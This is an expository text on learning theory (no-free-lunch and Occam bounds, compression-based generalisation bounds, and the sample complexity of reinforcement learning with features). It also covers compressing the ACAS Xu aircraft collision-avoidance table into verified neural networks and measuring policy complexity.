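Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a version of this result that doesn't assume all tables are equally likely. For any learning method and any number of examples less than half the number of situations, there is a task on which the method has at least a 1/7 chance of being wrong in at least 1/8 of cases, even though some table gets every case right.

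1. Choose 2m situations and make them equally likely. The learner sees at most half of them.
2. Pick an unseen situation and sort the possible tables into pairs that differ only in that row. Both tables in a pair produce the same examples, so the learner gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them.
3. Averaged over all tables, the learner is therefore wrong in half of the unseen situations, or at least a quarter of all 2m. At least one table must be as bad for it as the average.

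Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, published a computer-checked proof of this theorem.

Lattimore and Hutter think it is a mistake to treat all tables as equally likely. If the sky has been blue for 1,000 years, a learner who makes this assumption expects a green sky tomorrow just as much as a blue one. Almost all tables are incompressible, so an average over all of them mostly covers tables without any pattern. A learner that favours tables with short descriptions can do much better than chance on the few tables that have them. On average it does worse than chance on the others, but only very slightly, because the loss is spread over so many. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a learner beats chance if the tasks it faces also tend to have short descriptions, but they call this result extremely weak because the advantage may be tiny.

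### The Occam bound

A learner that considers fewer tables possible can get a much stronger guarantee. Suppose it commits in advance to a class H of rules, each of which picks an action for every situation. It then sees the right action in m situations, drawn independently from the distribution on which it will later be judged. If some rule in H is always right, the learner can pick any rule in H that fits all the examples. How large must m be for the learner to be 1 − δ confident that its rule is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases?

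1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong with probability greater than ε. A bad rule fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. The probability that any of them fits all the examples is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. This is no more than δ if

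m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Blumer and colleagues (1987) showed in *Occam's razor* that any fast method for finding a rule that fits the observations and has nearly the shortest possible description is also a fast method of learning.

A policy with 20 binary inputs and two actions has a table of 1,048,576 rows. Setting ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 means the learner must have a 99 per cent chance of producing a policy that chooses correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

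| Class of rules | Number of rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Act only if these inputs are on and those are off" | 3^20 | 532 |
| Any rule with a description of at most 200 bits | about 2^201 | about 2,900 |
| Any table at all | 2^1,048,576 | about 14.5 million |

The last figure is larger than the number of rows because random draws repeat some situations and miss others. It is also higher than necessary. If all situations are equally likely, a learner that memorises what it sees and guesses the rest averages 5 per cent errors after about 2.4 million draws. But after 2,900 draws it has seen less than 0.3 per cent of the rows and is wrong 49.9 per cent of the time.

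With a simple learning method for the first class, one example can determine many rows of the table. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* describes a learner that starts with all 40 possible conditions, "on" and "off" for each input. For each example where the right choice is to act, the learner deletes the conditions that the example violates. The first such example removes 20 conditions, which reduces the number of possible rules from about 3.5 billion to about a million.

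Often no rule in the class is always right. The learner can still aim to come within ε of the best rule's error, but the bound in *Understanding Machine Learning* on the number of examples then becomes 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², or about 116,000 for the 200-bit rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide the learner's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best rule in the class, and estimation error, which is the extra error from not finding that rule. A larger class reduces the approximation error but tends to increase the estimation error.

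### Short rules and small classes

The proof depends only on the number of rules, not their length, and short rules come into it because there are few of them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi illustrates this in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose numbers have the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, that leaves 168 rules. Most of them have enormous serial numbers, but by the formula above, 195 examples are enough to choose among them. A random selection of 168 rules would work just as well. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) likewise notes that Blumer's result also covers a small class of very complex rules.

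The guarantee is useful only if the class is small and contains a good rule, and 168 arbitrary rules are unlikely to include one. The learner also has to choose the class before seeing the examples. Otherwise it could wait for the examples, write down a table that fits them and invent a language in which that table has a one-bit name. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David compare choosing a language to a weak form of committing to a rule in advance. Any language is allowed as long as the choice doesn't depend on the examples.

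In a language fixed beforehand, memorised examples never have a short description. Each stored example for the 20-input policy takes 21 bits, 20 for the inputs and one for the action. A table of m examples therefore takes 21m bits, and the bound would require about 291 examples for each one stored to guarantee the table's accuracy. Kearns and Vazirani require a rule's length to grow more slowly than the number of examples, so that fitting the data also means compressing it.

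In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg defends the preference for simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. Sterkenburg points out that in a small enough class, every rule's error on the examples is probably close to its true error, so a learner that has chosen a poor class can usually tell. If the best rule of the form "act only if these inputs are on and those are off" is wrong 30 per cent of the time, it will also be wrong on about 30 per cent of a large sample, and the learner can try a different class. The class of all tables always contains one that fits the examples perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the table will be right on new inputs.

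The examples also have to be representative. In a case from Lattimore and Hutter, there are 16 situations, numbered 0000 to 1111 in binary, and the right answer is the first digit. If a learner sees only the first eight situations, the right answer is 0 every time. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If the learner sees a random selection, it will probably find the correct rule.

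### Large neural networks

Neural networks with about 4 million parameters can classify new photographs well after training on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. A simple count of rules implies that they should need far more data. At 32 bits per parameter, a network with 4 million parameters has 2^128,000,000 possible settings, so the Occam bound requires about 1.8 billion examples for ε = 0.05.

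The number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a class can fit. A rule of the form "act if the temperature is below *a*" has one parameter, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that 106 examples are enough to learn it to the standard used above, no matter how precisely a computer stores *a*. They also describe a one-parameter class, based on the sine function, that can fit any set of answers to arbitrarily many suitably chosen inputs.

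A better approach is to treat the rules in a class unequally. In the Occam bound, each rule gets an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. One can instead give a rule h whose code has K(h) bits a share of 2^(−K(h)), using codes that never begin with another complete code, so that the shares add up to at most 1. With n examples, it then holds with probability at least 1 − δ that every rule satisfies

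true error ≤ error on the examples + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) applies this bound to neural networks. The bound no longer depends on the size of the class, so a network with far more parameters than training examples can still generalise if it compresses well after training. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise the idea by starting from a probability distribution over parameter settings, chosen before training, with a penalty that depends on how far training moves the distribution.

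*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) considers a network that gets 10 per cent of its training images and 30 per cent of new images wrong. The formula above gives the following limits for different compressed sizes:

| Size of the description | Upper limit on the error for new images |
|---|---|
| 16 megabytes (4 million parameters, uncompressed) | 618% |
| 300 kilobytes | 94% |
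| 30 kilobytes | 37% |

The first limit is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. The paper achieved roughly the compression in the middle row, where the limit is non-vacuous but far from the true figure. The paper estimates that compressing the network to 30 kilobytes would make the limit practically useful.

Later bounds are much tighter. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), a compression method from 2022 brought the bound down to 40.9 per cent for MobileViT, an ImageNet classifier. The 2025 paper gives bounds for trained networks as they are. Most earlier methods compressed the network or added randomness to its parameters, so their guarantees applied to the changed version.

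*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) derived bounds from compressed language models. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counting each document as one example leaves too few examples for a tight bound, so the models must be compressed so heavily that they write poor text. The 2024 paper instead counts tokens, the word fragments that a model predicts, which gives many more data points. Its bounds are non-vacuous for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

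These bounds explain why a compressible network generalises, but not why training produces compressible networks, which it doesn't always do. A network that memorises n random yes-or-no answers needs a description of about n bits. However large n is, the formula then allows an error of √(ln 2 / 2), or 59 per cent, on new cases, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from flipping a coin.

Goldblum and colleagues suggest that networks are biased toward simple patterns and that real data tend to contain them. They found that the language model GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to number sequences generated by short formulas, and that even models with random parameters had a similar bias. They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained image classifiers on them. Compression bounds accounted for most of the classifiers' accuracy, even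 though the data had no spatial structure. The bias toward simplicity therefore seems useful well beyond the tasks the networks were designed for.

### Learning a table of action values

So far, each example has included the right action. An agent that learns from reward finds out only how good its chosen action was, so it also has to try the alternatives.

With 20 binary inputs and two actions, a table of action values has 2,097,152 cells. Suppose each action immediately pays one coin or nothing, with an unknown probability that differs from cell to cell. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean, about 3,970 tries per cell, or 8.3 billion in total, are enough to be 99 per cent confident that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value. Even if the payoffs weren't random, the agent would have to try every cell once, because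 a table treats each cell as unrelated to the others.

Delayed rewards make a full table harder to learn, because errors in the values of later situations carry over to earlier ones. Some cells may also be hard to reach. A simulator that can start from any situation lets the agent choose which cell to try next, but without one, the agent must reach a situation before it can try an action there.

### Sharing parameters between rows

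To learn faster, the agent can compute action values from features, which are numbers that describe a situation and an action. In the simplest case, the value is a weighted sum,

Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

The designer chooses the d features φ, and the agent learns the weights θ. After each step, the agent calculates the gap between its old and new estimates, as in Q-learning. It then changes each weight by the product of the step size, the gap, and the corresponding feature.

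The Q-learning vacuum cleaner learned that sucking up dirt on B was worthwhile, but its value for sucking on a dirty A was still 0. Suppose it instead had a single weight for sucking on any dirty square. The same experience on B would then raise both values to 1, and in a building with 1,000 squares it would raise all 1,000 values.

Sharing a weight between rows causes errors when the rows differ. Suppose the dirt on A is a permanent stain, so sucking is worth 0 there but 4 on a dirty B, while doing nothing is worth 1.5 on either square. If three quarters of the cleaner's attempts take place on B, the shared weight settles at around 3 and the cleaner keeps sucking at the stain. If three quarters take place on A, the weight settles at around 1 and the cleaner does nothing on either square, even though B's dirt can be removed. So the estimate for one situation depends on how often the agent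 visits others, which depends on its policy. A second weight would let the cleaner treat the squares differently, but it would have to learn about each one separately.

Sharing can also make the estimates grow without limit. Suppose situation X always leads to Y, the run then ends, and there is never any reward. The agent has one weight, w, and estimates the value of X as w and Y as 2w. Both estimates would be exactly right if w were 0, but suppose w starts at 1, with a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

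1. An update at X compares the old estimate w with the new one, 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The gap is 0.8w, so w grows by 8 per cent.
2. An update at Y compares 2w with the true value of 0. The gap is −2w and the feature is 2, so w shrinks by 40 per cent.

If the agent updates X and Y equally often, w approaches 0. But if it makes seven or more updates at X for each one at Y, w grows forever. This imbalance could occur if the agent learns from an uneven selection of recorded experience. In a table, an update at X wouldn't change the value of Y, so the estimate couldn't grow forever.

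### Compact representations that are hard to learn

Even if good weights exist, an agent isn't guaranteed to find them in a reasonable time. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* with an agent that moves through a tree, turning left or right at each step. A tree with 30 levels has 2^29 end points, or about 537 million. One of them gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The agent knows the whole tree except for which end point gives the reward. Each failed attempt rules out only one end point, so the agent needs about 268 million attempts on average.

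Yet the action values in this tree have a compact approximate description. Each point in the tree gets a random vector of length 1. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two different vectors is close to 0, while the dot product of a vector with itself is 1. The weights for each level are the vector of the point on the winning path at that level. Their dot product with a point's vector is therefore 1 for the point on the winning path and close to 0 for all the others. About 8,300 dimensions are enough to keep every error below 0.1, so roughly 250,000 weights replace about a billion values.

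The agent knows all the vectors, but they don't help it find the reward, because every end point has a set of weights that would fit just as well if the reward were there. The best policy is even more compact, at only 29 bits, one for each turn, but the agent still needs just as many attempts to find it.

This is consistent with the Occam bound, because the agent gets much less information from each attempt than a learner gets from an example with the right answer. In the Occam setting, each example has at least a 5 per cent chance of eliminating any given bad rule. In the tree, a failed attempt eliminates one path out of 537 million. An expert could teach the agent the whole policy by walking the winning path once. More generally, Du and colleagues note that if the best policy has a compact linear form, an agent that copies an expert needs only a polynomial number of demonstrations, while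 one that learns from reward may need exponentially many attempts.

The paper argues that such cases aren't contrived, because almost any choice of random features makes the tree hard. The tree is hard partly because the agent gets no feedback along the way. If it learned after each turn whether it was still on the right path, it would need at most 30 attempts. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee based on compactness alone, but tasks with more informative rewards can be much easier.

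Approximation errors also matter. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that an agent can learn efficiently in an environment without randomness if a weighted sum of the features gives the best action values exactly. Du and colleagues left open whether this also holds when there is randomness.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that finding a good policy can require a huge number of samples even when the optimal value of every action is a weighted sum of known features. The number of samples can be exponential in the number of weights or the number of steps, whichever gives the smaller result, even with a simulator that can start in any situation. In the paper's construction, each situation offers a huge number of actions with nearly perpendicular feature vectors, and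 one action is best. Its advantage is large at the first step but shrinks at every later step, and only the reward at the last step is random.

The agent could search through the actions at the start, but there are exponentially many. It could instead compare actions near the end, but their rewards hardly differ. Detecting a difference of g in noisy rewards takes on the order of 1/g² samples, so a difference of one in a million takes around a trillion samples to detect.

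Weisz and colleagues also review conditions that make learning efficient. For example, if the features can exactly represent the action values of every policy, not just the best one, an agent with a simulator needs only a polynomial number of samples.

### Policies, action values and world models

An agent can use a compact representation for its policy, its action values or its world model, and which of these has the shortest description depends on the task. Suppose the left lever is better than the right one on each of 1,000 slot machines, but by a different amount on each machine. The policy "always pull left" is very short, while the table of action values has 2,000 unrelated numbers. In chess, the world model is short because the rules fit on a page, but nobody knows a similarly short policy that always plays the best move.

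A short description isn't necessarily easy to learn, as the results for features and weighted sums show:

| What has a compact form | When a polynomial number of samples is enough | When the agent may need exponentially many |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy | An expert demonstrates it | The agent learns from reward alone, even if the form is exact |
| The action values | The form is exact for the best policy and nothing is random, or it is exact for every policy and the agent has a simulator | The form is only approximate, or it is exact for the best policy but rewards are random |
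| The world model | The total error in the predicted probabilities is small | Only the error in each separate probability is small |

The last row distinguishes two ways to measure a model's accuracy. If an action can lead to 10,000 equally likely situations, each has a probability of 0.0001. A model that assigns 0 to all of them is off by only 0.0001 on each, but it is useless for prediction. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their hardness result for world models uses the weaker standard, which measures the error in each probability separately, and that efficient methods exist under the stricter one.

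An agent also needs different evidence to learn each of the three representations. It can improve a world model with every observation, even without a reward, which would explain how Tolman and Honzik's unrewarded rats learned their maze. It needs rewards to learn action values, and either rewards or demonstrations to learn a policy directly.

An error in an action value does harm only if it changes which action looks best. If one action's value is 1 higher than any other's, the agent still chooses it even if every estimate is off by 0.4. But errors in a world model can build up when the agent plans far ahead. If each predicted step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a 50-step prediction has only about a 60 per cent chance of being entirely right.

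## Ways to compress a policy, with aircraft collision avoidance as the example

A shorter representation of a policy is exact if it reproduces every entry in the table and lossy if it gets some of them wrong. The simplest way to shorten a table is to merge rows with identical entries. Another way is to use symmetry. If an aircraft should turn left in one situation, it should turn right in the mirror-image situation, so the table needs only one of the two rows.

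A decision tree applies a series of tests to the situation, and each path through the tests ends in an entry. For the policy "act only if all 20 inputs are on", the tree tests one input at a time and stops at the first one that is off, so 20 tests replace 1,048,576 rows. But for "act if an odd number of inputs are on", the tree must test every input, so it needs a separate path for every row. A decision diagram is a tree whose paths can rejoin. For the second policy, all paths with an odd count can merge after each input, and so can all paths with an even count. The diagram then needs only 39 tests, one for the first input and two for each of the others.

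A finite-state controller compresses a history table. It has a fixed number of internal states, and each observation can move it from one state to another. The current state and observation determine the action. The vacuum cleaner that remembers only whether it has moved is a controller with two states.

The weighted sums of features described earlier are parametric functions, which are formulas with numbers that training adjusts. So are neural networks.

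| Form | Exact if | Lossy if |
|---|---|---|
| Merged rows | The merged entries are identical | The merged entries are only similar |
| Symmetry | The task is perfectly symmetric | The task is only roughly symmetric |
| Decision tree or diagram | Every path ends in a single correct entry | The designer limits its size and some paths end in an average |
| Finite-state controller | It has a state for every difference in the past that matters | It has too few states |
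| Parametric function | The formula happens to fit every entry | It doesn't, which is the usual case for large tables |

Any lossy representation becomes exact if the agent also stores a list of the entries it gets wrong and checks that list first.

### The ACAS Xu table

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried several of these methods on the table from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

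Seven variables describe a situation. Five give the horizontal positions and movements of the two aircraft: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. The sixth is the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude. The seventh is the previous advisory, which helps the system avoid switching advisories too often.

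The designers divided these variables into a grid and used dynamic programming, the backward calculation described earlier, to find the value of each advisory at every grid point. In the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, a collision carries a large penalty. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller penalty, so that the system doesn't alert pilots unnecessarily.

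The resulting table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points in regions where the values change smoothly. That left 120 million situations with five values each, or 600 million numbers. At four bytes per number, this is 2.4 GB, too much for the computers that regulators have certified for use in aircraft. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues aimed for less than 120 MB.

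### Why the system stores action values

A table that listed only the best advisory would need three bits per situation, or 45 MB in total, and would already meet this target. But the system also needs a measure of how much better one advisory is than another.

The collision avoidance system's sensors are imperfect, so it considers several situations it might be in, gives each a weight, and picks the advisory with the highest weighted average value. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the intruder will miss. "Clear of conflict" is worth 0 if the intruder will miss and −10 if it won't, while turning left is worth −1 either way. "Clear of conflict" is the best advisory in the more likely situation, but the system picks turning left, because its average value is −1, compared with −4 for "clear of conflict".

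The values also let the system handle several intruders using a table made for one. For each advisory, it can take the lowest value across all the intruders, then choose the advisory whose lowest value is highest. Designers can also tune the system by adding penalties to the values during flight, for example to stop it from ending a strong turn too early.

### Decision trees and neural networks

Merging repeated values made the table small enough for an earlier version of ACAS Xa, the airliner system, which gives only vertical advisories. The ACAS Xu table is much larger, and a method based on its symmetries couldn't shrink it enough without harming performance. Ordinary file compression doesn't help either, because the system would have to unpack the whole table into memory before using it.

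Julian and colleagues therefore turned to lossy methods. A weighted sum of the seven variables was useless. Its typical error was 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the values, so it did no better than guessing the average every time. Decision trees and a neural network worked much better:

| Representation | Size | Typical error in the values | Wrong advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
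| Decision trees | Up to 100 MB | More than 3.0 | More than 6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 0.923 | 2.02% |

Only the largest trees tested were more accurate than the network. Each question in these trees compares one variable with a threshold, so the trees divide the situations into boxes and assign a constant value to each. This is probably an inefficient way to represent slanted or curved boundaries between advisories.

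The network has about 600,000 parameters, a thousandth of the number of values in the table. Training took four days on four graphics processors and used every row. The network therefore has to guess only for situations between the grid points, whereas ordinary learning is limited by having to guess unseen rows. The network still gives a different advisory from the table at 2.02 per cent of the grid points, or about 2.4 million.

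### A loss function that protects the best advisory

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors. The loss is usually the squared error, which can be small even when the network gives the wrong advisory the highest value. Suppose turning left has a value of −1.0 and "clear of conflict" has a value of −1.2. One network estimates these values as −1.2 and −1.0, and another estimates them as −0.8 and −1.4. Every estimate is off by 0.2, so both networks have a total squared error of 0.08, but only the second gives turning left the higher value.

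Julian and colleagues made the loss asymmetric. If e is the estimated value minus the true one, the loss is

| | Estimate too low | Estimate too high |
|---|---|---|
| Best advisory | 4c × e² | e² |
| Any other advisory | e² | c × e² |

where c is a number greater than 1. The factor of 4 compensates for there being four other advisories for each best one. In the example, the first network's loss is now 0.2c while the second network's is still 0.08. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used c = 40 in a later version with an additional term. At that setting, the first network's loss is at least 100 times the second's.

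The network kept only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turning advisories with the squared error, but 90 to 94 per cent with the asymmetric loss. The overall error rate is lower than the share of turning advisories lost because most situations don't require a turn.

### Safety in simulation

Julian and colleagues tested the single network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors. The network had fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it was trained to imitate, but took 50 times as long to run. This is a serious problem because the system may have to evaluate hundreds of situations every second when there are up to 30 intruding aircraft.

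They solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation. Only one of them runs for any given situation. By then the designers had also changed the table to stop it from declaring an encounter over and then alerting again. The second comparison therefore uses a different table, along with a new set of 10 million encounters:

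| System | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% | 1 |
| Single network | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% | 50 |
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 1 |
| First set of small networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 0.97 |
| Final set of small networks | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 0.97 |

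The first set of small networks had 25 per cent more near collisions than the updated table. Part of the problem was a penalty for declaring "clear of conflict" too soon, which applied whenever the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight on. Where the penalty began to apply, the value of "clear of conflict" dropped abruptly from about 0 to −15 or less, which a small network can't easily represent. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back afterwards with a short formula, which reduced the near-collision rate to 1.564.

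The asymmetric loss had also tended to make the networks overstate the gap between the best advisory and the others, so the costs added during flight often no longer changed which advisory was chosen. Julian and colleagues retrained the networks using the advisory that was best after adding these costs, which lowered the rate to 1.451.

The final networks are about as safe as the table. They had about 21 fewer near collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they reverse turns slightly more often. The single network had a larger advantage over the table, at 18 per cent.

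A network can do better than the table it imitates because the table has values only at the grid points. Between them, the system in these tests used the values at the nearest point. Suppose turning always has a value of −1, while flying straight has a value of −4 when the intruder is 1,000 feet away and 0 when it is 2,000 feet away. If the value of flying straight rises steadily between these distances, turning is better up to 1,750 feet. But the table switches at 1,500 feet, halfway between the grid points, so it gives the wrong advisory between 1,500 and 1,750 feet. A smooth function that passes through the same values switches at the right distance. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted the aircraft seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision.

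This advantage may depend on how the system uses the table. Sydney Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as interpolating between grid points, which would remove the error in this example without a network.

### Verifying the networks

Someone can learn what a table does by inspecting every row, but a network's parameters mean little on their own. Running the network at every grid point shows what it does at those points, but there are far too many situations between them to test individually.

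*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to prove that a property holds for every situation in a region. Each unit in the ACAS Xu networks outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units output 0, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But each network has 300 units, which allows up to 2^300 combinations. Reluplex searches for a situation that violates the property and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds throughout the region. The problem is NP-complete, so no method can be fast for every network unless P = NP.

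They tested ten properties on the 45 small networks:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option under similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
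| Consistent advisories in a particular region (four properties, one network each) | Proved |
| Never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | No answer in time |
| After "weak left" with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False |

The researchers considered the 35 violations acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating the previous advisory. The remaining violation was a real compression error, where the network disagreed with the table. One successful proof took 50 hours for a single network.

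These properties are sanity checks on individual advisories. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) tests collision risk more directly, by looking for situations where a network gives an advisory that might make a collision unavoidable although a safer one is available. For a simplified vertical system, Reluplex found 3,957 such cases in 42,032 searches. About two thirds of these cases involved "clear of conflict".

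Many other cases were on the boundary between two advisories, such as "climb" and "descend". In some places, the network can pass the test only if it switches between them at one exact point, which an approximation can't be expected to do. The test also doesn't distinguish errors introduced by compression from those already in the table.

### Following whole encounters

To prove that a system is safe, one has to follow whole encounters, because a questionable advisory may be harmless if the system corrects it a second later, and a series of reasonable advisories can still end in a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer followed whole encounters for simplified vertical and horizontal systems.

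1. Divide the possible situations into small cells and find every advisory the network could give in each cell.
2. Start with all the cells where an encounter can begin.
3. Work out every cell the aircraft could reach one second later.
4. Repeat the last step until a near collision is possible or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no near collision, the system is safe under the assumptions about how the aircraft move. The horizontal system required 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. Both systems were safe under fairly strict assumptions. In the vertical case, for example, the intruder had to stay level.

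The vertical proof failed when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. The network could issue advice to descend, then reverse it because the aircraft was still climbing, and do this repeatedly. A rule against reversing more than once made the system safe again. The horizontal proof failed when position readings could be off by 5 per cent. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a proof can fail even if the system is safe.

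In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from near collisions, assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the networks' advice and an intruder that flies straight. In less than a minute, they found encounters in which the early ACAS Xu networks lead to a near collision. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Random testing can easily miss such cases. When the altitude difference was changing, 1.5 million simulations found an average of only 0.07 such cases.

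Bak and Tran analysed the networks and not the original table, so their result doesn't show how many of these failures came from compression. Many involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, where a collision may be hard to avoid with any policy.

Their method depends on rounding each situation to a grid before running the network. As they point out, the network then behaves like a large lookup table again, and a computer can check every row by running the network on it. With rounding, they proved the system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but they did not prove it safe for all speeds.

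### The state of the work in 2025 and 2026

The version of ACAS X that regulators have accepted still uses a lookup table. According to Sydney Katz and colleagues, certifying systems that contain neural networks will require new regulatory processes. The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still includes them among its benchmarks.

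Another approach is to store a list of the network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified horizontal and vertical systems. They ran each network at every grid point and recorded the table's advisory wherever the network's was different. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point, checks the list and uses the network only if that point isn't listed. This guarantees the table's advisory at every grid point, but gives up the smooth transitions that may have helped the earlier network beat its table.

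| System | Grid points | Correct without the list | Networks | List of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The list is large because each exception has to record the whole situation as well as the advisory. In the vertical system, this takes about 280 bytes per exception.

Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB or more that an ACAS X table would need, but their simplified systems have far fewer grid points, and their networks store only the best advisory, not the action values. A plain table with one byte per advisory would take 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one, less than the networks and lists together. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact list would reduce the vertical system's total to about 20 MiB.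 But a plain table would take 17.4 MiB with four bits per advisory, which is enough to distinguish nine advisories. For the full ACAS Xu, which they estimate would have about 1.2 billion grid points in each of its parts, the networks and lists could turn out smaller than a plain table.

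## How much information a policy uses about its situation

Replacing the 2.4 GB ACAS Xu table with a 2.4 MB network greatly reduced the storage the policy needs, but each advisory still depends on the situation about as much as before. Policy complexity measures this dependence. It is the mutual information between situations and actions, or how many bits about the situation the choice of action carries on average:

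I(S; A) = Σ P(s) × π(a | s) × log₂ [π(a | s) / P(a)], summed over all situations s and actions a.

Here P(s) is the probability of situation s, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in that situation, and P(a) is how often it takes that action overall. If the agent behaves the same way in every situation, π(a | s) always equals P(a), so every logarithm is 0 and the policy complexity is 0. The maximum policy complexity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. ACAS Xu has five advisories, so it can't use more than about 2.32 bits per decision, however large its table is.

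Policy complexity can be high even when description length is low. Suppose an agent sees a number from 1 to 1,024, all equally likely, and presses the button with that number. A very short program can do this, but the policy complexity is 10 bits, the maximum for 1,024 buttons.

A policy can also have low complexity but need a long program. For example, a table with 1,048,576 equally likely rows might list "wait" everywhere except in a random 1 per cent of rows, where it lists "act". A program has to record which rows are exceptions, which usually takes about 85,000 bits. The policy complexity is only 0.08 bits, because the agent nearly always waits.

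In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) also distinguish policy complexity from the amount of data an agent needs to learn a policy and from the number of operations it needs to carry the policy out.

### Trading reward for information

Suppose an agent makes a single choice in each situation and its policy complexity can't exceed some limit C. It wants the highest average reward,

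V = Σ P(s) × π(a | s) × Q(s, a), summed over all situations and actions,

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in situation s. Naftali Tishby and several collaborators worked out the solution, which takes four steps.

1. Replace the limit with a price. The agent maximises βV − I, where β is the amount of information it will spend to gain one unit of reward. A looser limit corresponds to a higher β. (With natural logarithms, one unit of information is 1.44 bits.)
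2. In situation s, shift a tiny amount of probability from action b to action a. This changes βV in proportion to β × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)], and I in proportion to ln[π(a | s)/P(a)] − ln[π(b | s)/P(b)]. The overall frequencies P(a) and P(b) also shift slightly, but to first order this has no effect on I.
3. If the policy is already the best one, no such shift can improve it. So βQ(s, a) − ln[π(a | s)/P(a)] must be the same for every action the agent uses in s.
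4. Solve for the policy:

π(a | s) = P(a) × e^(βQ(s, a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities in each situation add up to 1.

The probability of an action is therefore proportional to its overall frequency times the exponential of β times its value. The overall frequencies depend on the policy, so they appear on both sides of the equation. A standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with a guess for the frequencies, calculates the policy, averages it to get new frequencies, and repeats until they converge.

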